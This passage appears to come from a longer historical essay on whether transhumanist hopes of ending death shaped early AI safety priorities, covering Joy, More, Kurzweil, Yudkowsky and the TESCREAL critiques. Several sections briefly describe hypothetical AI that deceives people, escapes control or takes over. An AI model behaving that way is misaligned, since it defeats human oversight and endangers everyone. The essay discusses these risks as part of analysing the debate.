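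If a test found that people who hope for life extension forecast earlier dates for superintelligence, their hope might have biased their forecasts, but their forecasts could also have produced the hope. A woman of forty who expects superintelligence in 2045 for purely technical reasons has to stay alive for only a few more decades to see it, and cryonics would be sensible insurance against dying just before it arrives. If she had expected it in 2200, she might never have thought about living that long.

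One could try to tell these apart by following the same people for several years and seeing which changed first, but the public LessWrong survey files don't allow that. Although many respondents took the survey more than once, the organisers scrambled the order of the answers to protect their privacy, so nobody can match a person's answers from one year to the next.

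## People who shared the belief and people who did not

A few well-known people published their views on both death and what should be done about dangerous technology. They are too few to show how common any view was, but they can show whether one belief always comes with the other. Someone who hated death but did not put AI risk first would show that hating death was not enough to produce that priority, and someone at peace with dying who worried about AI would show that it was not required.

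| Person | Wanted to end death? | Main concern | Preferred remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Joy | No | Robots, engineered diseases and nanotechnology | Give up the dangerous research |
| Jeff Kaufman | Only mildly | Extinction from any cause | None proposed in his essay |
| Aubrey de Grey | Yes | Ageing | Medical research |
| Max More | Yes | Freedom to innovate | Faster progress, with legal liability for harm |
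| Ray Kurzweil | Yes | Progress, with safeguards | Give up only a few specific designs |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes | AI | Safe AI at first, later a worldwide ban |

### Joy's proposal

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book in which people became almost immortal by merging with machines. Joy thought Kurzweil was understating the dangers and said so at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a cover story for *Wired*.

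Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together. Unlike a bomb, an engineered virus or a tiny machine could copy itself, so one accident might spread everywhere. Nuclear weapons also need rare materials and large factories, whereas he expected that small groups could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. He thought that by 2030 computers would be about a million times as powerful as those of 2000, which might be enough for an intelligent robot and, soon afterwards, for robots that made improved copies of themselves. He had spent his career trying to make software reliable and did not expect this to go according to plan.

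Joy considered two ways to survive the technologies without giving them up. People could settle other planets, but most would have to stay behind, and the danger might follow those who left. They could also build defences, such as the nanotechnological "immune system" that Drexler had proposed, but Joy thought a defence that powerful might itself attack living things. That left relinquishment, his term for limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

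Joy listed near immortality among the attractions of the new technologies, but he doubted that a person moved into a machine would still be the same person, or even human. He wrote that nobody should pursue near immortality "without considering the commensurate increase in the risk of extinction". He saw immortality as only one of several utopian dreams and was more drawn to fraternity, in which people find happiness in the happiness of others. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30%. Someone who hopes for little more than an ordinary life would gain almost nothing by accepting that risk.

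He modelled relinquishment on the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to the 1972 international convention. He admitted that commercial laboratories would be much harder to inspect than military ones, and that companies would lose some secrecy and everyone would lose some privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct and report colleagues who broke it. The precedent was less encouraging than he made it sound, since the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly kept a very large weapons programme.

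Joy's essay is good evidence that a person can fear intelligent machines without wanting to end death. I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had both warned by the 1960s that machines could be hard to control, but they are weaker examples. Good's proviso that the machine must be docile doesn't depend on a premise about ageing, though he could have hoped for an end to death without mentioning it in his argument.

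### What the transhumanists replied

In March 2000 M. E. Smith, a subscriber to the Extropians' mailing list, predicted that many members would disagree with Joy's view that the end of humanity could and should be prevented. The first reply distinguished the end of humanity from the end of "humanity as we know it".

More answered in May, in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that relinquishment was unworkable and unethical. Six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them medicine, wealth and weapons, and governments had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If only the responsible countries stopped, the technology would belong to the irresponsible ones. He therefore wanted open societies to move faster and develop defences. He accepted that a runaway superintelligence was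 a danger and wanted more thought about how to limit it, but his main answer was for people to merge gradually with their machines, so there would be no separate species to fight.

More's ethical argument relied on the anti-death commitment. He wrote that he also worried about human extinction and saw it happening every day, one person at a time: "We call this serial extinction of humanity 'aging and death'." He argued that holding back the technologies that might stop it would make us complicit in those deaths.

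This is a strong statement of the commitment, but More's conclusion barely depends on it. He already thought that relinquishment could not work and that trying it would put dangerous technology in worse hands, and the deaths from ageing were a further objection. Anyone who agreed with the first two points would reject relinquishment even if they were content with a normal lifespan.

More also wrote that even if relinquishment did improve our chances of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice, because he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate". This objection rested on his values rather than on practical grounds. He valued the growth of knowledge, intellect and spirit above survival, and a world that cured ageing and then stopped progressing would not have satisfied him. So where More's values did decide his position, the deciding value was the posthuman ideal,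 which also led Bostrom to class permanent stagnation as a catastrophe.

Kurzweil was more conciliatory. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he wrote that he shared Joy's concerns and often defended him against people who thought the dangers impossible. Joy quotes Kurzweil as giving humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through".

Kurzweil still rejected giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of making everything smaller, which thousands of separate projects were doing. Banning it would drive the work underground, where terrorists might end up with the only experts. It would also mean telling millions of cancer patients that nobody would develop their treatments. He accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Another safeguard would make each machine fetch its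 copying instructions from a secure central server, so it could not reproduce on its own.

Kurzweil gave much the same reasons 23 years later, when an open letter asked laboratories to pause training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (Kurzweil, 2023), he explained that he hadn't signed because the criterion was too vague, those who paused might fall behind those who didn't, and AI had great benefits to offer in medicine and other fields.

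Kurzweil also had an unusually personal interest in the timetable. According to Fortune, he expects that around 2030 the most diligent people will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress adds more than a year to their remaining life expectancy each year. He was born in 1948, so he would then be about 82 and could easily die during a ten-year delay. He told NPR's Manoush Zomorodi, in an interview carried by Jefferson Public Radio (2025), that he wasn't guaranteeing immortality, only a way to "keep going without getting older".

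If the wish to live biased anyone's view of a pause, it plausibly biased Kurzweil's. But many people who expected no benefit from longer life made the same objections about vagueness and rivals, and almost everybody shares the worry about cancer treatments.

Yudkowsky sided with More and Kurzweil at this stage. In February 2001 he told the Extropians that the threats Joy described were "more or less real", but that Joy's remedies were unworkable. He compared Joy to someone who would scream and run in circles if aliens landed, and said he would rather ask the aliens for their passports.

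### The proactionary principle

In 2004 Extropy Institute held an online summit against the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe. Max More turned the discussion into an alternative, *The Proactionary Principle*. It starts from people's freedom to innovate, which he calls valuable and even critical to humanity. He argues that regulators should consider the harm a restriction causes, including the benefits people lose, as well as the harm it prevents.

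Counting ageing greatly increases the estimated harm from delaying technology. A later version of *The Proactionary Principle* (2008) lists relief from "the ravages of aging" among the reasons for developing new technology. A post of the same title on the longevity blog Fight Aging! is blunter, blaming relinquishment for "millions of avoidable deaths from disease and aging". Someone who accepts death at eighty-five can use the same principle but will count less harm from delay.

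More applied this thinking to AI in a 2023 essay. The futurist David Wood, who also hopes for great things from AI, disagreed with it. More had repeated a list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, including that the AI is agentic, uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. If all eight must hold and they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is the product of their probabilities. This is 0.4% if each is 50% likely and 43% if each is 90% likely, so the result depends heavily on the guesses. The conditions are also unlikely to be independent, because an AI that deceives people and improves itself is harder to control.

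In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) objected that there are many separate routes to disaster, such as hacking, design flaws and clashes between AIs, and that their risks add up. Four independent routes with a 5% chance each give about a 19% chance of at least one disaster. In a comment, More replied that he had been uneasy about multiplying probabilities and had avoided it in his own list. He thought Wood's approach made sense for AI risks in general, but not for the doom scenario he was addressing. He also denied wanting AI without safety measures, pointing out that he had called for companies to be legally liable for harm.

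Neither man's calculation depends on how bad death is. They share most of their hopes but disagree about how many ways things could go wrong and whether a government agency would help. More has an older, broader distrust of regulators, which could explain his opposition to stopping AI about as well as his hatred of death does.

### Losing everyone at once

Aubrey de Grey is the closest case to a direct test, because he knew the field of AI and left it. In the interview *Dr. Aubrey de Grey*, he recalls leaving artificial intelligence because he thought he had better try to work on ageing himself.

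*Not Very Anti-Death* (2012), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, quotes a man who was asked about existential risk. He answered that he had never been convinced that eliminating humans "all in one go" was much worse than eliminating 150,000 a day. The only difference he could see was that the slower schedule produced more people in the long run, "but so what?" Kaufman disagreed with him.

De Grey's reasoning follows from a person-affecting view. Everybody now alive dies in both cases, and people who never exist lose nothing. But he leaves out timing, since a child who dies tomorrow loses decades she would otherwise have lived, and far more if he is right that a cure for ageing is within reach. As Bostrom had argued in 2003, people who hope for such a cure have a stronger reason than most to prevent extinction. De Grey did not think AI was harmless, but he still spent his career working on ageing.

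Kaufman, by contrast, asked readers to imagine an Earth that can support only a limited number of people at a time. If death ended, as many people would be alive in any year as before, but they would be the same individuals instead of successive generations, so the total number of years lived would not change. In that case, ending death would be valuable only to the extent that a year in a long life is better than a year in a short one.

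Kaufman wasn't sure that a world without death would be better. People would keep their friends and have time to master difficult subjects, but there would be far fewer children, and the old might have trouble moving on from what they first learned. Counted in years of life, extinction would be a much greater loss than the continuation of death. If ten billion people could live on Earth for another million years, that would be 10¹⁶ years of life. If ending death made each of those years 10% better, it would add the equivalent of 10¹⁵ years, while extinction would lose all 10¹⁶. Kaufman called the loss of all that future happiness "incredibly bad".

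Kaufman and de Grey disagree about whether a new person makes up for one who has died. De Grey thinks not, so he counts each death as a complete loss and doesn't count it as a loss when future generations are never born. Kaufman thinks a new life largely makes up for an old one, at least when you add up the value of lives, so he sees little loss in one generation replacing another and a total loss in extinction. I'm not comfortable with either position in its pure form. Most people would grieve for a friend without being consoled by a birth elsewhere, and would also think it terrible if nobody were ever born again.

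Kaufman's post shows that someone can reach the moral premise behind much of AI safety while doubting that ending death matters very much. The post is about extinction in general, and he doesn't say in it how likely he thought an AI catastrophe was.

### Yudkowsky, Soares and the ban

Yudkowsky never gave up the wish to go on living. In an interview with the journalist John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he argued for living forever with a "proof by induction on the positive integers", the same argument his version of Harry Potter gives Dumbledore. He admitted that he couldn't really imagine himself a trillion years later. The interview dates from about 2016, when he already thought that AI would turn out badly by default.

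Horgan asked Yudkowsky what he would do as king of the world. Yudkowsky imagined gathering researchers on an island to work on AI without publishing anything that brought the danger closer. He did not propose a ban, saying that computers were everywhere and that he couldn't see how any law he might reasonably decree would delay AI for very long.

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were asking for that kind of law worldwide. In January 2026 Yudkowsky defended it in an online debate with More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, all of whom he had known since the Extropian years. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a self-described hardline supporter of AI, describes the treaty Yudkowsky wanted. The United States and China would agree to a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, and would be prepared to bomb data centres in a country that tried. Yudkowsky said he would count this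 as a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war.

More replied that everyone alive is already dying of old age and that AI could help to prevent it. He had made the same argument against Joy 26 years earlier. It holds only if the AI is likely to leave people alive. Yudkowsky thinks that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, so it would not save anyone from old age. He objects that programmers using those methods cannot see inside the systems well enough to know what goals they have.

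Yudkowsky also sees making humans more intelligent as a way to the future he hopes for. According to Stellar Moments' summary of the debate, *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he has "some hope" for this approach because many humans start out friendly, and one can tell whether an enhanced person has kept their values, which one cannot do with a machine trained to say the right things. He was also fairly receptive to uploading, and imagined a hundred very paranoid uploads altering one of their number at a time and checking the result. Mindplex found him sceptical about augmentation, but it was discussing a different idea, merging with AI. A ban would allow time for the gradual enhancement that he had dismissed as too slow in 1998.

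He reconciles the two positions by treating the ban as a delay in reaching a cure for ageing. Some people who might have lived to see the cure will die while the ban lasts, but he accepts this because he believes that having no ban would kill them too.

Soares seems to believe it as well. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he has not paid into his retirement account for ten years and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. Not saving for retirement is stronger evidence of belief than a statement in a book, though a person who expected a superintelligence to make everyone rich might also stop saving.

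In the January debate, Yudkowsky told the others that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". That seems right about most of what they said. Sandberg thought that many imperfect safeguards might be enough. Max More doubted that several AIs with different training would all turn against people, and feared that only an authoritarian world government could enforce a ban. The computer scientist Mark Miller raised a related objection in a separate conversation with Yudkowsky. Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* introduces that conversation as a disagreement between people with similar long-term goals. Miller thinks a pause would make it more likely that a single superintelligence ends up in charge, which he regards as the greatest danger.

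### Did the hope of ending death affect the remedy?

De Grey, More and Kurzweil all wanted to end death but did not put AI risk first, and Joy feared intelligent machines without sharing that commitment. The anti-death commitment was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for making AI risk a priority. It could still have made people much more likely to worry about AI, just as smoking causes most cases of lung cancer despite being neither necessary nor sufficient for the disease.

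In 2000 and 2001, opinion on relinquishment as a remedy split along the same lines as opinion on death. Joy, who could do without immortality, wanted to give up the research, while More, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky wanted to continue it and make it safe. Each also thought the policy he disliked was impractical. More put the chance of successful relinquishment at practically zero, while Joy thought there was a solid basis for hope. There was probably some wishful thinking on both sides.

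Yudkowsky's doubts about bans can't have come only from wanting AI soon, because by 2016 he badly wanted more time and still didn't believe that a law could provide it. Circumstances had also changed by 2025. In 2001 he thought a small private team might build a superintelligence, and nobody could have inspected every office with a few computers in it. The leading systems of the 2020s are trained in enormous data centres, which inspectors can find. Sandberg warned in the debate that this may not last, since AI is becoming more efficient and needs less hardware.

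Yudkowsky kept his hopes when he came to support stopping AI, so they can't have ruled it out, but they do seem to affect how long he would stop it for. Joy wanted people to stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge and find other things to live for. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt until someone can build minds smarter than ours safely, and would regard never building them as a tragedy. Someone content with an ordinary lifespan can support either policy, but someone who wants a posthuman future can accept only a temporary halt.

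Six people are a small sample, and they did not form their opinions independently. De Grey, Kurzweil and More were all keynote participants at the 2004 summit. Joy became alarmed after reading Kurzweil and went back to Drexler's *Engines of Creation* for the details. Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky on death before disagreeing with him. Even those who didn't share the commitment had learned much about these dangers, or the arguments around them, from people who did.

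The most useful case would be someone who worked full-time on the danger of superintelligence around 2000 and was content with a normal lifespan. Joy comes closest among the people discussed here, but he went back to making software more reliable, while Yudkowsky, who hoped to live forever, ran an institute.

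## What historians and critics conclude

Historians of transhumanism mostly try to explain the movement itself and treat AI safety as one of its later branches. Critics of the AI industry tend to start from today's companies and work backwards. Together they have established that the early AI safety groups shared people, mailing lists and vocabulary with the campaign against death. They have had more trouble showing that the wish to end death made those groups worry about AI.

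### Histories built from texts

Apolline Taillandier, who studies the history of political thought, took the title of *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021) from an early essay by Yudkowsky. She read mainly American sources from the 1960s onwards on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence, and found three pictures of the future. In the "Promethean" future, individuals use technology to free themselves without limit. The "spontaneous" future depends on the market, which supposedly orders knowledge better than any planner could. The "scalar" future comes from adding up individual interests rationally over the long term. She regards all three as liberal but thinks they partly conflict.

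If the three futures correspond to the three technologies in that order, the wish to save one's own life appears mainly in the writing on cryonics. By the time the same circles wrote about superintelligence, they were reasoning about total welfare, as Bostrom did in "Astronomical Waste". But classifying texts can't show what motivated the writers. Someone can sign up for cryonics for their own sake and still base their arguments about AI on the welfare of everyone who might ever live.

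Taillandier's essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* describes libertarian, liberal and conservative versions of the posthuman future. Their stories range from revolutionary change to reducing existential risk so that intelligence and civilisation survive. "Conservative" suits Bostrom's warnings better than it suits More's principle of "Boundless Expansion", though it is a surprising word for people who hope to rebuild human nature.

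With the political theorist Duncan Bell, Taillandier later traced this history back to the First World War. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) begins with two British scientists, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, who expected biology to lengthen life, abolish disease and eventually produce posthuman beings who would settle the solar system. Bernal imagined people spending 60 to 120 years in an unmodified "larval" state, occupied "in dancing, poetry and lovemaking", before having new senses and limbs grafted on. Both men were socialists who thought that to get there, humanity had to get rid of capitalism. Liberal versions of transhumanism became dominant only during and after the Cold War, when the movement's centre shifted to the United States and its members embraced computing as well as biology.

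People hoped for much longer lives decades before anyone founded an institute for AI safety, and in the 1920s people who held that hope had quite different political priorities. The hope alone therefore can't explain why a later generation that shared it turned to AI.

Bell and Taillandier also document the movement's connection with eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Haldane criticised mainstream eugenicists for using obsolete biology to justify inequality, but still wanted to stop the "inevitably inefficient one per cent" from being born. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a eugenicist too.

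Julian Huxley's connection to the cryonics movement is weaker than the shared word "transhuman" suggests. Farman points out that Ettinger adopted the word in a 1972 book without mentioning Huxley, although he devoted several pages to Huxley's brother Aldous. Ettinger took many of his ideas from science fiction, including the idea of storing personalities electronically. Some of that fiction may have drawn on Bernal, so Bernal could have influenced Ettinger indirectly.

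In his own history of transhumanism, Bostrom emphasizes other forerunners, including Condorcet and Benjamin Franklin, who wished for a way to embalm people and revive them later. Writers can make the movement look respectable or sinister by choosing where to start its history. A founder's own record of what he read and what he concluded from it is better evidence than a writer's choice of forerunners. Yudkowsky left such a record about Vinge's novel, and it links the novel directly to his work on AI.

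### Fieldwork and the comparison with religion

Farman, an anthropologist, has studied people preparing for cryonic preservation. His description of cryonics as transhumanism's "catchment site" is good evidence about how the wider movement gathered, but less direct evidence about AI safety, which he discusses only briefly. He also names Tyler Emerson as a founder of the Singularity Institute in 2000, though Emerson became its executive director only in 2004.

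His main criticism is about intelligence more than death. He argues that transhumanists value only the kind of mind that a computer could reproduce, and that they put its spread above human interests. He cites Bostrom's view that it would be an existential disaster if humanity survived but never became posthuman. On this reading, people may have come to the movement through cryonics and found an ideology that treated their own survival as secondary.

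Other fieldwork shows that people who hope to escape death can behave very differently from one another. Cohen (2021) studied Alcor's members and People Unlimited, a group also based in Scottsdale, Arizona. The cryonicists accepted that they would die and tried to give themselves the best chance of revival. Members of People Unlimited considered themselves immortal already, because they "live in the future". People can hold either attitude without having any opinion about AI.

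Farman also describes the anthropologist Anya Bernstein's research on Russian transhumanists, who have their own history in pre-revolutionary and Soviet thought and place more weight on family and community than their American counterparts do. They too seek life beyond death while dwelling on extermination and the end of the world. This is some of the better evidence that the two preoccupations are linked, since Californian libertarianism can't explain why they appear together in Russia. It doesn't show which came first, and a general fear of extinction is not the same as a research programme on AI.

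Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, proposed an explanation for the pairing in 2010. In Farman's summary, Geraci sees the hope that machines will replace humanity and bring about a better world as an extension of Christian ideas of apocalypse and salvation. Vinge's 1993 paper resembles those ideas, with a superhuman power arriving within a generation and bringing either extinction or immortality.

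However, a purely technical argument would have the same outline as a religious one. If a machine can do nearly anything, the best and worst results will both be extreme, whether or not the person making the argument misses religion. Farman objects that the religious reading overlooks what is new in transhumanism. He prefers Jon Bialecki's study of Mormon transhumanists, which finds that Mormonism and transhumanism "rhyme". Both include hopes of raising the dead, for instance, and Mormons who noticed this deliberately built on it. What these believers did with the similarity is stronger evidence than a similarity noticed by a scholar.

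Hoyle (2024), in *Imagining Techno-Transcendence*, questions whether to look for key believers at all. She treats transhumanism as a set of shared imaginings that people reproduce through conferences, films, products and public figures such as Kurzweil, and argues that whiteness and masculinity are central to it. Her approach helps explain how someone could absorb transhumanist hopes without joining a transhumanist group. It is less useful for explaining why Yudkowsky or Bostrom reached a particular conclusion, because that requires studying individuals.

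### Was the talk of safety a disguise?

Gleiberman makes the most direct claim about motive. She calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and describes two ways transhumanists learned to present their aims as humanitarian. One was to advertise the lives that new technology would save, as de Grey did with ageing. The other was to warn that the same technology might destroy humanity, and to offer to develop it safely. She thinks the second worked better because it answered the charge of naive optimism in advance. She calls this "inoculation", meaning that people admit a project's flaws early so that later attacks do less damage.

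Her evidence for continuity is good. She compares the Extropians' goals with the projects an effective altruist fund wanted to support in 2022 and finds them strikingly similar. She also quotes Bostrom saying in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed machine intelligence, which shows that his warnings about the technology did not mean he opposed it.

Her evidence for a strategy is weaker. Her main document, James Hughes's 2002 paper on the advantages of stressing safety, appeared after Bostrom and Yudkowsky were already worried. Bostrom had been warning about superintelligence for four years by then, and he had begun on the Extropians' own list, where there was no sceptical public to win over. Yudkowsky's private doubts dated from 2000. Hughes's advice can't have caused their worry, though they may have learned from him how to talk about it.

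It is also hard to say what would count against the theory, since under it a transhumanist's praise for a technology counts as promotion and his warnings count as inoculating the public. A demand to stop would be awkward for the theory. Gleiberman wrote in 2023 that effective altruists thought bans on superintelligence were wrong-headed, but Yudkowsky and Soares now call for a worldwide ban, and people don't promote a product by campaigning to make it illegal. She is still right about their ultimate aim, because they hope that people will build superintelligence some day.

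Gleiberman's other objection doesn't depend on anybody's motives. Borrowing from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, she complains that Bostrom slides from "if" to "then", describing a scenario nobody can rule out and then treating it as something governments should prepare for, at the expense of problems that already exist. Her example is his remark in 2003 that there was no warrant for dismissing the possibility of machines with greater than human intelligence within fifty years. Her complaint about where attention should go was fair, but Bostrom's remark looks quite sensible twenty-three years later.

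### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, widened the accusation. In a 2024 paper, they argue that transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism form one bundle, "TESCREAL", which has roots in eugenics and drives the race to build AGI. Cosmism here means the hope that minds descended from ours will spread through the universe, Rationalism means the community around LessWrong, and longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most.

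*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) draws on the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism used to trace money and connections between organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. It identifies four features common across the bundle: overlapping origins and members, a belief in both utopia and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and influence over very rich people. It also concedes that many people who work on AGI don't subscribe to these ideologies.

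Torres gives more detail about efforts to avoid death in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Bostrom is a customer of Alcor. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was one of 25 people who signed up with Nectome, which aims to preserve brains for later uploading, and he put $180 million into a rejuvenation company. On the link with eugenics, Torres notes that Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and that Bostrom once listed less intelligent people having more children as a possible existential risk. Torres also found an email to the Extropians' list in which Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

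This shows that prejudices about intelligence were present in the movement, which is a serious matter, but it doesn't show much about ageing. A eugenicist ranks people by their supposed quality, while the anti-death commitment applies to everyone who grows old. Someone could reject every claim about inherited intelligence and still want to cure ageing, as many people do. The facts about Altman do concern death, but he is a latecomer who leads a company racing to build AGI, and his investments can't explain why the Singularity Institute chose safety in 2002.

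Bostrom and Yudkowsky began to worry about AI turning on its creators between 1998 and 2002, when nobody was close to building AGI. Torres writes that some people began to worry about this "as the AGI finish line got closer", which may be true of some who became concerned more recently.

Torres also defines membership loosely, counting anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies. A woman who reads LessWrong for its essays on probability and gives to malaria charities on the advice of effective altruists would count, even if she has no wish to live past eighty-five and has never worried about AI.

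Torres also charges that transhumanists invented a secular religion to promise themselves eternal life, and that longtermists would mourn the eight billion deaths in an AI catastrophe much less than the trillions of people who would then never be born. Someone might be guilty of both, but the two motives lead to different policies. In Bostrom's models, concern for the living favours developing AI quickly, while concern for the far future favours safety. The early groups put safety first, so the second charge fits them much better than the first.

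One of Torres's own examples supports this. Someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, and he answered that enough should survive to rebuild, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". The answer is chilling, and it fits poorly with the claim that his first concern was that nobody should die.

The fear of death appears more clearly among those who want to develop AI faster. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called these preventable deaths a form of murder. The paper treats this as a longtermist obligation, which seems wrong, since Andreessen was talking about car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. Those kill people who are alive now or soon will be, and most people would like to prevent such deaths whatever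 they think of ageing.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) takes the thesis further and argues that the threat of apocalypse, instead of stopping members of the bundle, "animates their quest to develop it first". It adds that the humanity they promise to save excludes Black and other marginalised people. The point about racing fits those who founded AI companies because they distrusted their rivals, but not MIRI, which decided not to build advanced AI and then asked everyone else to stop.

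### Becker and the wish to escape

Adam Becker, a science writer trained in physics, gives death a more central role. Hachette, his publisher, describes his book *More Everything Forever* (2025) as an attack on Silicon Valley's "foolish obsession with immortality, AI paradise and limitless growth". Becker calls the underlying belief an "ideology of technological salvation".

The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) uses Kurzweil as an example. He expects that people who are alive in 2029 will be able to go on living, and he hopes to bring back a version of his dead father. If he dies too early, which he admits "would be a setback", he will leave instructions for robots to sort through his belongings and scan his frozen body. The wish to escape death clearly shapes his hopes for AI.

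Kurzweil is an optimist who declined to sign the 2023 letter asking for a pause. His case shows how a fear of death can lead to confidence in AI. Explaining why other people came to fear AI would require a similar record from someone who did, and Yudkowsky's shows the opposite pattern. In 1998 he became more frightened of the singularity as he stopped trusting his hope of living through it.

Becker also argues, according to Grossman's (2025) review of *More Everything Forever*, that the exponential growth in computing power that Kurzweil relies on will end, that we understand little about how brains work, and that AGI is "at best a long, long way off". His psychological explanation depends on these technical claims more than it may seem to. The fear of dying is a plausible explanation for why clever people believe in powerful AI if the evidence for it is very poor, but there is much less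 to explain if the evidence is good. AI has advanced so far since the book came out in April 2025 that the technical argument has become difficult to sustain.

### Replies to the critics

James Hughes, whose strategy paper Gleiberman used as evidence, became one of the main defenders of the philosophies that Gebru and Torres criticize under the acronym TESCREAL. He and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher, replied to them in a post called "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", and were still making the argument on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025). Hughes and Sennesh share some of the criticisms of Silicon Valley's billionaires, but they object that grouping the philosophies together condemns each by its association with the others and leaves out its progressive wing.

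The people in these quarrels disagreed too much to have had a single programme. Hughes, who knew the quarrels first-hand, had described in *The Politics of Transhumanism* how *Extropy* magazine committed itself to radical libertarianism, which most of the young American men on its list shared. In *The Extropian Creed*, Ben Goertzel, who later spoke at the Singularity Summit, mocked the Extropians' utopia as "Social-Darwinist".

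Transhumanism had a left wing, but that doesn't show that the left wing had much to do with AI safety. Yudkowsky met the institute's first donor on the Extropians' list, and Thiel, an early and generous donor, was a libertarian. The reply is more convincing as a defence of transhumanism than as a history of these groups.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label describes something real. Andreessen and Yudkowsky reach opposite conclusions about AI but share several assumptions, much as Republicans and Democrats share beliefs that a medieval peasant would notice, such as that leaders should be chosen by voting. Brennan lists four shared assumptions, none of which is about ageing or death: human minds are not unique, the future will soon become very strange, AI will do much to determine how it goes, and our descendants can and should spread across the stars.

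Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat the assumptions behind a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist may well accept the arguments about AI and reject transhumanism. Brennan also thinks the dispute over priorities is mostly about facts, since people with the same ethics would set different priorities if they disagreed about the risks. For example, Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. Someone who valued the far future as much as Ord does, but saw no danger in AI, could think this high enough to consider banning aeroplanes for a time.

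Brennan goes too far in adding that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Even if facts can settle whether AI is dangerous, they can't settle whether a permanent ban would be a tragedy. That depends a good deal on how much one values the posthuman ideal.

A more general reply is that a claim's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Suppose a man becomes an engineer because his brother died in a bridge collapse. His grief may explain why he inspects bridges carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the steel is cracked. Similarly, Bostrom's claim that great intelligence doesn't guarantee good values has to be judged by studying minds and machines, not by his contract with Alcor.

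The origins of a view matter when we must rely on judgement we can't check, as with most early estimates of the chance of doom. They can also help explain why a group didn't examine an option. If nearly everyone who thought hard about superintelligence in 2005 wanted it to exist eventually, they may have worked much less on how to enforce a lasting ban than on how to build it safely. That would be a bias in the field even if all their arguments were sound.

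### How later researchers arrived

Defenders of AI safety often point out that most people now in the field never belonged to a life-extension group. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how people join the field, looking at online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They conclude that several overlapping communities have merged into one, whose members recruit newcomers and produce knowledge in ways that reinforce each other. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed worked on the project, adds that members of this community have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

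This supports the defenders up to a point. A student who enters the field through a careers adviser or a prize has taken a different route from the Extropians who came through cryonics. But the new routes are linked to the old ones. Ahmed and colleagues name effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk as the field's foundations, and Bostrom supplied many of the ideas behind the last two. Newcomers mainly inherited his argument about future generations, which people can accept even if they are content to die at eighty-five.

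A close community might also preserve its founders' assumptions after its members have forgotten the reasons for them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) repeats a warning from Ahmed's study that shared jargon, tight networks and a reliance on reputation could produce a monoculture. It proposes that researchers be required to publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge them. In such a community, the belief that humanity should one day build superintelligence might survive long after most members stopped thinking about immortality.

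Some evidence suggests that the monoculture is incomplete. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how AI might go wrong and what to do about it. Many gave the traditional answer, that a misaligned AI might take over, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected. Seventeen interviews can't show how common each opinion is, but they suggest that newcomers don't simply repeat what the founders thought.

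Some researchers came to AI safety with little influence from Bostrom. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) traces the field to old worries about a singularity and also to the recent use of machine learning in critical infrastructure. An engineer can work on making power station software reliable without having a view about the distant future. The presence of such engineers shows that the field has broadened, but it is weaker evidence about the early priorities, because they may not rank superintelligence first.

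### Other explanations for the early priorities

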